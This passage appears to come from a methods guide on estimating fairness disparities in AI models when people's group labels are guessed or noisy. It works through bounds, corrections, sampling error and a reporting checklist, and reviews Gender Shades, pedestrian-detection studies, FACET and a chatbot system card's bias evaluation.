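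Suppose 100 loan applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood. Census data suggest that 60 of them belong to group A and 40 to group B, and the lender's records show that 70 were approved. Since at most 40 of the approved applicants can belong to B, between 30 and 60 must belong to A. If 30 do, the approval rate is 50% for A and 100% for B, a gap of 50 points in B's favour. If 60 do, the rate is 100% for A and 25% for B, a gap of 75 points in A's favour. The true gap could be anywhere between these extremes. More applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood would not narrow this range, because neither dataset records both an applicant's group and the lender's decision.

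For any set of people with the same predictors, the limits are

lowest number of approved members = members + approved − everyone, or zero if that is negative

highest number of approved members = members or approved, whichever is smaller

Summing these limits over all combinations of predictors gives the limits for the whole population. Kallus and colleagues prove that, with two groups and no further assumptions, no narrower range is possible.

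An annotator's label can be used in the same way as a surname. In the earlier test set of 100 darker-skinned and 900 lighter-skinned people, annotators have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. They label 180 people "darker", of whom 90 are, and 820 "lighter", of whom 10 are darker-skinned. The model makes an expected 22.5 errors on the people labelled "darker" and 42.5 on those labelled "lighter". Darker-skinned people could account for anywhere from none to all of the 22.5 errors, and for between 0 and 10 of the 42.5. The true gap in error rates, darker minus lighter, could therefore be anywhere from −7.2 to +28.9 points. It is actually 15 points, but the evaluator cannot tell which group the model serves worse without an assumption about how the model's errors are related to the annotators' errors.

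Better labels narrow the range quickly. At 99% sensitivity and specificity, it runs from 5.3 to 16.4 points. Predictors of the outcome also narrow it. If the model always failed on some recorded type of picture and never on any other, the evaluator would know each group's errors from its share of those pictures. Kallus and colleagues show that the range shrinks to a single value only when the predictors determine either the group or the outcome for practically everyone.

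Assumptions can also narrow the range of possible disparities. If group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same predictors, the disparity equals the probability-weighted estimate from the previous section, but Kallus and colleagues consider this unrealistic when there are only a few predictors, such as surname and address. A milder assumption is that group shares change smoothly with the predictors. For example, the share of approved applicants who are Black should not jump between incomes of $50,000 and $51,000. The two datasets cannot confirm such an assumption, although they can rule out one that is too strict.

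Kallus and colleagues tried the method on US mortgage applications from people who had stated their race. With county, income or both as predictors of race, every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but all were wide and included zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the range. The smoothness assumption narrowed the income-only range enough to suggest that lenders approved white applicants at about the same rate as Black applicants or a higher one.

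Their other test had better predictors. It used data on 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely, to examine how often a dosing algorithm recognised patients who needed a high dose. Gene variants that affect the dose also differ in frequency between racial groups, so they predict both outcome and race. With these variants alone, the range showed that the algorithm was less likely to recognise the need for a high dose in Asian patients. Even with the patients' other medicines added, the data did not show whether the algorithm did better for white or Black patients.

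### Two estimates that can enclose the true disparity

Elzayn and colleagues get narrower ranges by using a small sample with reference labels. Their method combines two estimates from the previous section, both based on each person's probability of belonging to the group: the weighted gap and the slope from regressing the outcome on the probability. The two have different biases:

weighted gap = true gap − C₁ / variance of true membership

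regression slope = true gap + C₂ / variance of the probabilities

C₁ is the average covariance between outcome and true membership among people with the same probability. When the outcome is a model error, C₁ is positive if members have more errors than non-members with the same probability. C₂ is the average covariance between outcome and probability within each true group. It is positive if people who look more like members to the labeller have more errors than others in their own group. When both are positive, the weighted gap is too low and the slope is too high. When both are negative, the weighted gap is too high and the slope is too low. In either case, the true gap lies between the two estimates. When the signs differ, it lies outside that range.

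| Earlier example | Weighted gap | Regression slope | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 darker-skinned people in 1,000, three annotators, random mistakes | 12.4 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Underexposed pictures all labelled "darker" | 6.7 points | 10 points | 0 |

In the underexposure example, C₁ is negative because the model errs on 10% of the truly darker-skinned people labelled "darker" and on 30% of the lighter-skinned people with that label. C₂ is positive because the model errs more often on lighter-skinned people labelled "darker" than on other lighter-skinned people. An evaluator who did not check the signs would report a gap of 7 to 10 points when the true gap is zero.

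The check is to compute both covariances in the labelled sample. The weighted gap is always the slope multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, so both estimates show the same group as worse off and, sampling error aside, the range never includes zero. The evaluator's confidence about which group is worse off therefore depends entirely on the signs of the two covariances. A random sample of 100 people from the underexposure example would contain about ten mislabelled people, with about three model errors among them, which is too few to establish either sign.

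Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on models that predict whether people vote, in six southern US states where voters report their race. They used 150,000 voters per state and pretended to know the race of only 1,500 of them. For the rest, they calculated probabilities from names and addresses. The ranges contained the true disparity between Black and other voters, allowing for sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times, and at most 5.5 times, narrower than those from Kallus and colleagues' method. On a much smaller dataset about reoffending, with reference labels for half of 1,226 people, they report ranges only 1.69 times narrower on average.

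The comparison favours the newer method because Kallus and colleagues' method uses no cases where both race and outcome are known. A harder test would be to compare the newer method with an estimate from the 1,500 labelled voters alone, without the probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues say the older ranges run from about −50 to +50 points, so ranges a quarter as wide would still span about 25 points. If a fifth of the 1,500 voters were Black, an ordinary 95% interval for the gap in predicted turnout, calculated from those voters alone, would span at most 13 points. The correction with a validation subset, described in the previous section, is therefore the first thing to try when the labelled sample is random. The enclosing estimates are more useful when other evidence establishes the signs.

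The evaluator needs to calibrate annotators' vote shares before using them in this method. As before, the evaluator can use the share of true members at each vote count. Alternatively, the evaluator can follow Elzayn and colleagues, who regress true membership on the uncalibrated probability in the labelled sample and use the predictions. For a true positive rate, the probabilities have to be calibrated among the positive cases, such as the patients who have cancer. The evaluator also needs to check the signs again for each model and each measure of disparity.

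### A model that looks fair on guessed labels

A small measured gap is reassuring only if the guessed groups resemble the true ones. Wang and colleagues compare each guessed group with the true one using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of any kind of case. If 10% of the guessed group's pictures are underexposed but 25% of the true group's are, the distance is at least 15 percentage points. They prove that a model's error rate on the true group can exceed its error rate on the guessed group by at most this distance.

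The distance is hard to measure directly. The simpler limit given earlier, the share of members the annotators missed, holds only when the guessed and true groups are the same size. Suppose annotators recognise all 100 members of a group but also include 100 outsiders. They have missed nobody, but if a model errs on 10% of the guessed group, all 20 errors could be on the 100 true members, which would make the true error rate 20%.

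When an evaluator compares two groups, the largest possible differences between each group's measured and true error rates add up. Suppose a test set has guessed groups of 200 and 800, and 10 people in each really belong to the other. The measured rates can then be off by at most 5 points and 1.25 points, so a model with equal measured error rates could have a true gap of 6.25 points. To guarantee a true gap below 10 points, the evaluator could pass only models with a measured gap below 3.75 points.

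When the annotators' mistakes run mostly one way, unequal measured rates can leave a smaller worst-case gap than equal ones. In the earlier case, up to 10 of the 200 people in the small guessed group are outsiders and nobody is missing from it. If the model errs on 6% of both guessed groups, the true gap could be as large as 6.1 points, to the disadvantage of the large group. If it errs on 8.7% of the small guessed group and 6% of the large one, the true gap cannot exceed about 3.2 points in either direction. Bharti and colleagues prove that, in general, equal measured rates minimise the worst-case gap only when the labeller wrongly puts equal numbers of people in each group.

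Random labelling mistakes do less damage than these worst cases, but they still do some. Wang and colleagues randomly changed the group labels of 10% to 50% of the people in two financial datasets, then trained models to meet fairness limits on the altered groups. The models met those limits on the altered groups but broke them on the true groups, and by more as the share of wrong labels rose. Models trained against the worst case stayed within the limits on average, but made more wrong predictions. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a detector of faked face videos, which performed more unevenly across the true groups as they flipped more of the group labels in its training data.

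### Adding sampling error

All these ranges describe only the people in the test set, so an evaluator drawing a conclusion about people in general also has to allow for chance in who was included. Kallus and colleagues do this by estimating both ends of the range and moving each outwards by its own margin of error. In the opening example, the range of 3.4 to 9.9 points becomes −1.3 to 15.3. Eight wrong labels are enough to make the measured gap statistically insignificant, half the 16 needed to erase it.

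The choice of annotators also adds uncertainty. With correct labels, the 9-point gap would have a standard error of 2.7 points. Suppose one annotator did all the labelling, and the gap would vary between annotators with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard error is then √(2.7² + 3²), or 4.0 points, and the 95% interval widens from 4–14 points to 1–17. Ten times as many images would reduce the standard error only to 3.1 points, because more images don't reduce the variation between annotators.

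The bootstrap can include both sources:

1. Draw a new set of images at random from the test set, with replacement. If some people appear in several images, draw people instead.
2. Draw a new panel of annotators in the same way, and keep all the labels that each chosen annotator gave to the drawn images.
3. Rebuild the group labels from these annotators' votes and compute the gap.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the gaps.

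If the evaluator corrects the gap with a validation subset, each resampling round should also redraw that subset and recompute the correction. Resampling works poorly with three annotators, since one round in nine would draw the same person three times. Listing the gap from each annotator's labels is then more informative. Neither approach detects a mistake that all the annotators make, so the evaluator still needs the worst-case range.

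Correction also widens the interval. In the test set with 100 darker-skinned people, the measured gap was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 12.4. Dividing by the shrinkage factor p + q − 1, which is 0.49 here, raises the estimate to 15 points and widens the interval to about 4.6 to 25.4. If the evaluator estimated p and q by checking 50 people in each guessed group, the interval widens further, to roughly 3.7 to 26.3. With the same annotators and a group that makes up 1% of the test set, correction would multiply the interval's width by 12.

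### Few people at the dark end of the scale

Estimates for small groups contain both sampling error and label error. Suppose an evaluator tests a face detector on 1,000 people whose skin tone annotators have labelled on the Monk scale.

| Monk shades | People | Missed faces | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 4–7% |
| 5–7 | 340 | 27 | 8% | 6–11% |
| 8 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4–23% |
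| 9 | 14 | 3 | 21% | 8–48% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 10–70% |
| 8–10 merged | 60 | 9 | 15% | 8–26% |

The miss rate for shade 10 is nearly useless by itself, because it would fall to zero if the two missed people really had a lighter shade. Merging shades 8 to 10 narrows the interval from 10–70% for shade 10 alone to 8–26%, and seven of the nine missed people would have to belong in shades 5–7 before the difference from shades 1–4 disappeared. After merging, confusion between shades 8, 9 and 10 also no longer affects the miss rate, which helps when annotators often disagree by one shade.

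The detector missed 15% of the merged group, shades 8–10, but two-thirds of that group have shade 8, so the rate mostly describes them. It missed 25% of the people with shades 9 and 10. The gap in miss rates from shades 1–4 is 20 points for shades 9–10, 10 points for shades 8–10 and only 4 points if the evaluator merges everyone from shade 5 upwards. A company that wanted to report a small disparity could do so by choosing wide groups.

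The data cannot show whether the detector is worse for shades 9 and 10 than for shade 8. If it were equally good for all three, five or more of the nine misses would still fall among the 20 darkest people about 13% of the time by chance. Fitting a trend across the whole scale would give a more precise estimate for shade 10, but 940 of the 1,000 people have shades 1 to 7, so the estimate would depend largely on the assumption that the pattern among them continues at darker shades.

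The best compromise is to fix the merged groups before seeing the model's results, use them for the main comparison, and report the count for each shade. When recruiting, an evaluator can also set a quota for the darkest skin within the merged group, as the FDA's draft rules for oximeters do. Estimating a miss rate of 25% to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 people, so this test set needs about 50 more people with shades 9 and 10.

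## Reporting a disparity and judging a published one

Readers can judge how much incorrect group labels might have changed a disparity only if the evaluator publishes the necessary details. The table shows what an adequate report might contain, using the previous section's invented test set of 1,000 people and some further invented details.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the label stands for | The skin shade that people would choose for themselves |
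| Scale and groups | Monk scale, shades 8–10 ("darker") against 1–7 ("lighter"), fixed before the test |
| Annotators | Professional annotators in five countries, who saw the whole photograph but not the detector's output |
| Labels per person | Ten, two from each country, combined by taking the median |
| Excluded cases | 40 more people, because most annotators answered "cannot tell"; the detector missed 12 of them |
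| Agreement by group | Two annotators disagreed about the group for 15% of people labelled darker and 4% of people labelled lighter |
| Known error rates | 60 random people from the darker group rated themselves, and all chose shades 8–10, so more than 10 wrong labels in that group are unlikely |
| Measured disparity | The detector missed 30 of 200 darker-skinned people and 48 of 800 lighter-skinned people, a gap of 9 percentage points |
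| Corrected estimate or range | 3.4 to 9.9 points if up to 10 people in the darker group belong in the lighter one and there are no mistakes the other way; −1.3 to 15.3 with sampling error |
| The claim | The detector missed a larger share of the darker-skinned people in this test set; the test does not establish a gap for people in general |

The four counts in the row for the measured disparity are easy to publish, and readers can use them to work out how many wrong labels would erase the finding. They can't do that from two percentages alone. The wording of the claim also has to match what the label stands for.

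### What published papers leave out

Barrett and colleagues checked 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 against a shorter list. Only nine papers described the labelling process in detail, analysed the uncertainty in the labels and reported how many people had each skin tone. Of the other 41 papers, 34 did not analyse uncertainty, 10 did not describe the process, 8 did not name the scale and 7 were unclear about who the annotators were. In seven papers, the dataset's creators labelled the images themselves, but only two of those papers explained how. Four papers used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin-tone categories.

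The three criteria are not very demanding. A majority vote among annotators could count as an analysis of uncertainty, and a paper could meet all three without comparing any label with a reference label. One author reviewed the papers, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

Good documentation and robust findings do not always go together, as two well-known evaluations show. Barrett and colleagues put *Gender Shades* among the 41 and *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* among the nine, yet wrong labels are a much less plausible explanation for the main result of *Gender Shades* than for that of *Predictive Inequity*.

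### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Three annotators, including the two researchers, labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers then merged types I–III into "lighter" (681 people) and types IV–VI into "darker" (589 people), because a type estimated from a photograph could easily be off by one.

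| Program | Error rate, darker | Error rate, lighter | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12.9% | 0.7% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 16.5% | 4.7% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 22.4% | 3.2% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines its error rate as 1 minus the positive predictive value. On that definition, 20.8% would be the share of men among the darker faces *classified* as female. The paper's other figures fit only if it is the share of darker-skinned women whom the program classified as men.)

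Howard and colleagues rightly object that nobody checked these types against the proper questionnaire. But the disparity depends only on whether people are on the correct side of the boundary between types III and IV, and the published percentages show how many would have to be on the wrong side to erase it. (The paper does not include the calculations that follow.)

Microsoft's program misclassified about 76 people in the darker group and 5 in the lighter one. The gap would disappear if about 41 of those 76 were really lighter-skinned. The number is also about 41 for Face++, and about 69 for IBM. Forty-one is only 7% of the darker group, but all 41 would have to be people the program misclassified.

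The choice of countries makes it very unlikely that labelling mistakes created the gap. The darker group includes 224 people from Senegal and Rwanda, where the dermatologist put nobody in the lighter group, so there were probably few borderline cases among them. Microsoft's program made about 37 errors on darker-skinned South Africans. Even if all 37 people were really lighter-skinned, a small gap would remain. Labelling mistakes unrelated to the program's errors would only have made the gap look smaller.

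The gender labels need a separate check because they serve as both the group label and the reference answer. If annotators labelled a man as a woman and the program correctly classified him as male, the test would count an error on a woman. For Microsoft's program, the error rates for darker-skinned women and men would be equal only if about 44 of the 271 people labelled as darker-skinned women were actually men. The annotators used names and titles such as "Ms" as well as the photographs, so that many mistakes are hard to believe. However, the labels allow only two genders, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out transgender identities.

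One of the study's checks is more fragile. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the pictures were consistent. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one in the other groups. But the lighter group had only 91 people, and nine wrong labels would be enough to erase that gap if all nine belonged to people the program misclassified.

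There is good evidence that the programs failed more often on people who looked darker-skinned to the annotators, especially women. The evidence that skin tone was the cause is weaker. About 97% of the darker group sat in African parliaments and 87% of the lighter group in European ones, so the groups also differed in ancestry, dress and hairstyle. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Xiang and colleagues' later finding that CLIP judged gender largely by hairstyle makes that explanation more credible.

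The error rates are out of date, since they come from the versions on sale in April and May 2017. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points.

### Skin tone and pedestrian detection

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, asked whether programs that detect pedestrians work less well for people with darker skin. They used BDD100K, a set of street pictures taken from cars in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. In an early trial, even the same annotator often labelled the same small picture differently on separate occasions, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels, for example 60 by 170.

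For the training pictures, three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each person as lighter (Fitzpatrick types I–III), darker (types IV–VI), "cannot be determined" or "not a person". The researchers kept a person only if at least two workers agreed on lighter or darker, which excluded 1,466 of 4,979 people, or 29%.

The headline results come from a different set of pictures, in which the researchers themselves labelled 387 people as lighter and 100 as darker. As a check, they compared the share of darker-skinned people in the two sets, which was 22% by the workers' labels and 20.5% by their own. These similar shares are weak evidence that the workers and researchers would label the same person the same way. The two groups labelled different pictures, and even two annotators who each label a fifth of the same crowd "darker" could choose entirely different people.

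Wilson and colleagues measured average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or draws boxes where there is no one. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is high enough. The table gives the averages for eight detectors.

| Overlap required | Lighter | Darker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |
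| 50% | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |

The detectors found darker-skinned pedestrians about as reliably as lighter-skinned ones, but drew less accurate boxes around them. Part of that difference may come from the reference boxes. In BDD100K, a person's box often includes an umbrella or suitcase, while the eight detectors were trained on a dataset that usually excludes them. When the researchers trained one of the detector designs on BDD100K instead, its gap at 75% overlap fell from 9.5 points to 6.3.

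The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues warn that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points, a deliberately cautious margin, and that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. A rough calculation, not from the paper, that treats average precision as a simple success rate gives a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 22 points for the 11.2-point gap. On that approximation, one wrong label could make the gap statistically insignificant and 14 could erase it, if all of them were on people the detectors had failed to locate accurately. The eight detectors' results are not independent confirmations, because the researchers tested all eight on the same 100 people.

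Such mistakes are easier to imagine here than in *Gender Shades*. A pedestrian in shadow may look darker-skinned to an annotator and also be harder for the detector to distinguish from the background. Wilson and colleagues tested part of this explanation by separating day from night. At 75% overlap, the detector trained on BDD100K still had a gap of 5.5 points in daylight. At night the gap reversed, with darker-skinned people 11.5 points ahead, but there were only 15 of them. Nighttime darkness therefore does not explain the overall gap, though shade during the day still might contribute to it.

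Missing labels may explain the night result. The paper mentions 144 large pedestrians at night, but its table of lighter and darker people includes only 84. If both counts are right, 42% of the large pedestrians at night had no skin-tone label. Annotators may have recognised darker skin at night only in good light, which would also have helped the detector.

The size limit leaves out even more of the difficult cases. One detector scored about 91% on the large, labelled pedestrians at 50% overlap, but 56.9% on all the people in the pictures. So the test does not show whether skin tone affects the detection of distant pedestrians, whom detectors are most likely to miss.

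### Later tests with pedestrians

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues ran eight other detectors on the 3,513 people whom Wilson and colleagues' workers had labelled. They counted a person as missed if no box reached 50% overlap. On average, the miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. But YOLOX and RetinaNet had gaps of 31 and 28 points, and the average gap for the other six detectors was only about 0.2 points.

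The researchers revised the paper in October 2024 and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. In the revised version, the average gap is 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant and is close to the 0.6 points that Wilson and colleagues found at the same overlap. Three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often. Citations of the 7.5-point gap, or of the original title, refer to a result that the researchers have replaced.

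Both versions use the same labels, so the revision does not show whether those labels were right. Random labelling mistakes could still make a real gap look smaller than it is. But the revised result removes much of the evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians at close range.

In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues found a much larger difference by age, with detectors missing 46.6% of children and 26.9% of adults on average. Annotators had guessed who was a child, and their guesses could be related to the detectors' errors, because a person who looks small in a picture is both easier to mistake for a child and harder to detect. At the average rates, the gap would disappear if about 156 of the 591 people labelled as children were actually adults the detector had missed. Mistakes on that scale are unlikely, because two annotators agreed well on age, with a kappa between 0.83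 and 0.93 depending on the dataset.

Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tried to avoid guessed labels by adding a driving simulator to their tests. They argue that the effect of skin tone cannot be separated from those of distance, light and weather in real pictures. In a simulator, the evaluator can place chosen pedestrians in the same fog or darkness and change only the skin tone, which the program records. They found that skin tone affected one widely used detector, but the effect depended on the mix of people in the scene. Light from simulated streetlights may not reflect off simulated skin as it would in real life, so the results still need checking against photographs.

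### FACET

For real photographs, Pathiraja and colleagues used FACET, a benchmark with 50,000 labelled people in 32,000 images that Meta released in 2023. FACET meets several items on the reporting list. Its labels are described as *perceived* skin tone and use the Monk scale. Annotators could mark several shades for one person when they could not settle on one.

An evaluator who uses these ranges has to report how they count people whose shades fall on both sides of the boundary. In an invented example, a detector misses 5 of 100 people whose shades are all on the lighter side, 15 of 100 whose shades are all on the darker side, and 5 of 50 whose shades fall on both. The gap is 10 percentage points if the evaluator leaves out the 50, 8 points if each of them counts as half a person in each group, and 6.7 points if each counts fully in both. None of these choices is wrong, but readers can't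 compare the result with another unless they know which one the evaluator made.

FACET also records whether each person is well lit, dimly lit, underexposed or overexposed. Pathiraja and colleagues left out the last two categories because they reflect camera settings more than the light in the scene. That makes sense for a study of driving in the dark, but an evaluator worried about labels should look at the underexposed and overexposed pictures. If the disparity is much smaller among well-lit people, exposure may have produced part of it.

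Even with good labels, the claim should cover only pictures like those in FACET, because the skin-tone disparity reversed on Xiang and colleagues' collection, where the pictures are more posed.

### Bias results in a chatbot's system card

Chatbot developers can compare groups without photographs. In July 2026, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for GPT-5.6. Its chapter on bias has one subsection, "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", which is OpenAI's term for testing whether ChatGPT treats its users differently, for example depending on whether a user's name suggests a woman or a man. The table of contents shows the next chapter starting on the same page, so the chapter on bias is less than a page long.

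When the user is invented, the label stands for the group that the name suggests, and the test works only if the model makes the same association. Suppose the model treats a tenth of the "female" names as male and a tenth of the "male" names as female. A true difference of 5 points between the groups would then appear as 4. A reader should look for the list of names, who decided what each name suggests, and separate results for individual names. The claim should be about users with names common among women, since many women have other names or never give the chatbot their name.

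The outcome also needs a definition. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, argue that researchers often go straight from a general aim, such as equal treatment, to a score, and recommend first defining what counts as a harm or benefit, which characteristics should make no difference to it, and which factors can justify a difference. For example, a chatbot might reasonably give simpler explanations to users who have said they are new to a subject. Giving simpler explanations because a user has a woman's name could be a harm even when every sentence is accurate and polite, and a score that counts only offensive answers would miss it.
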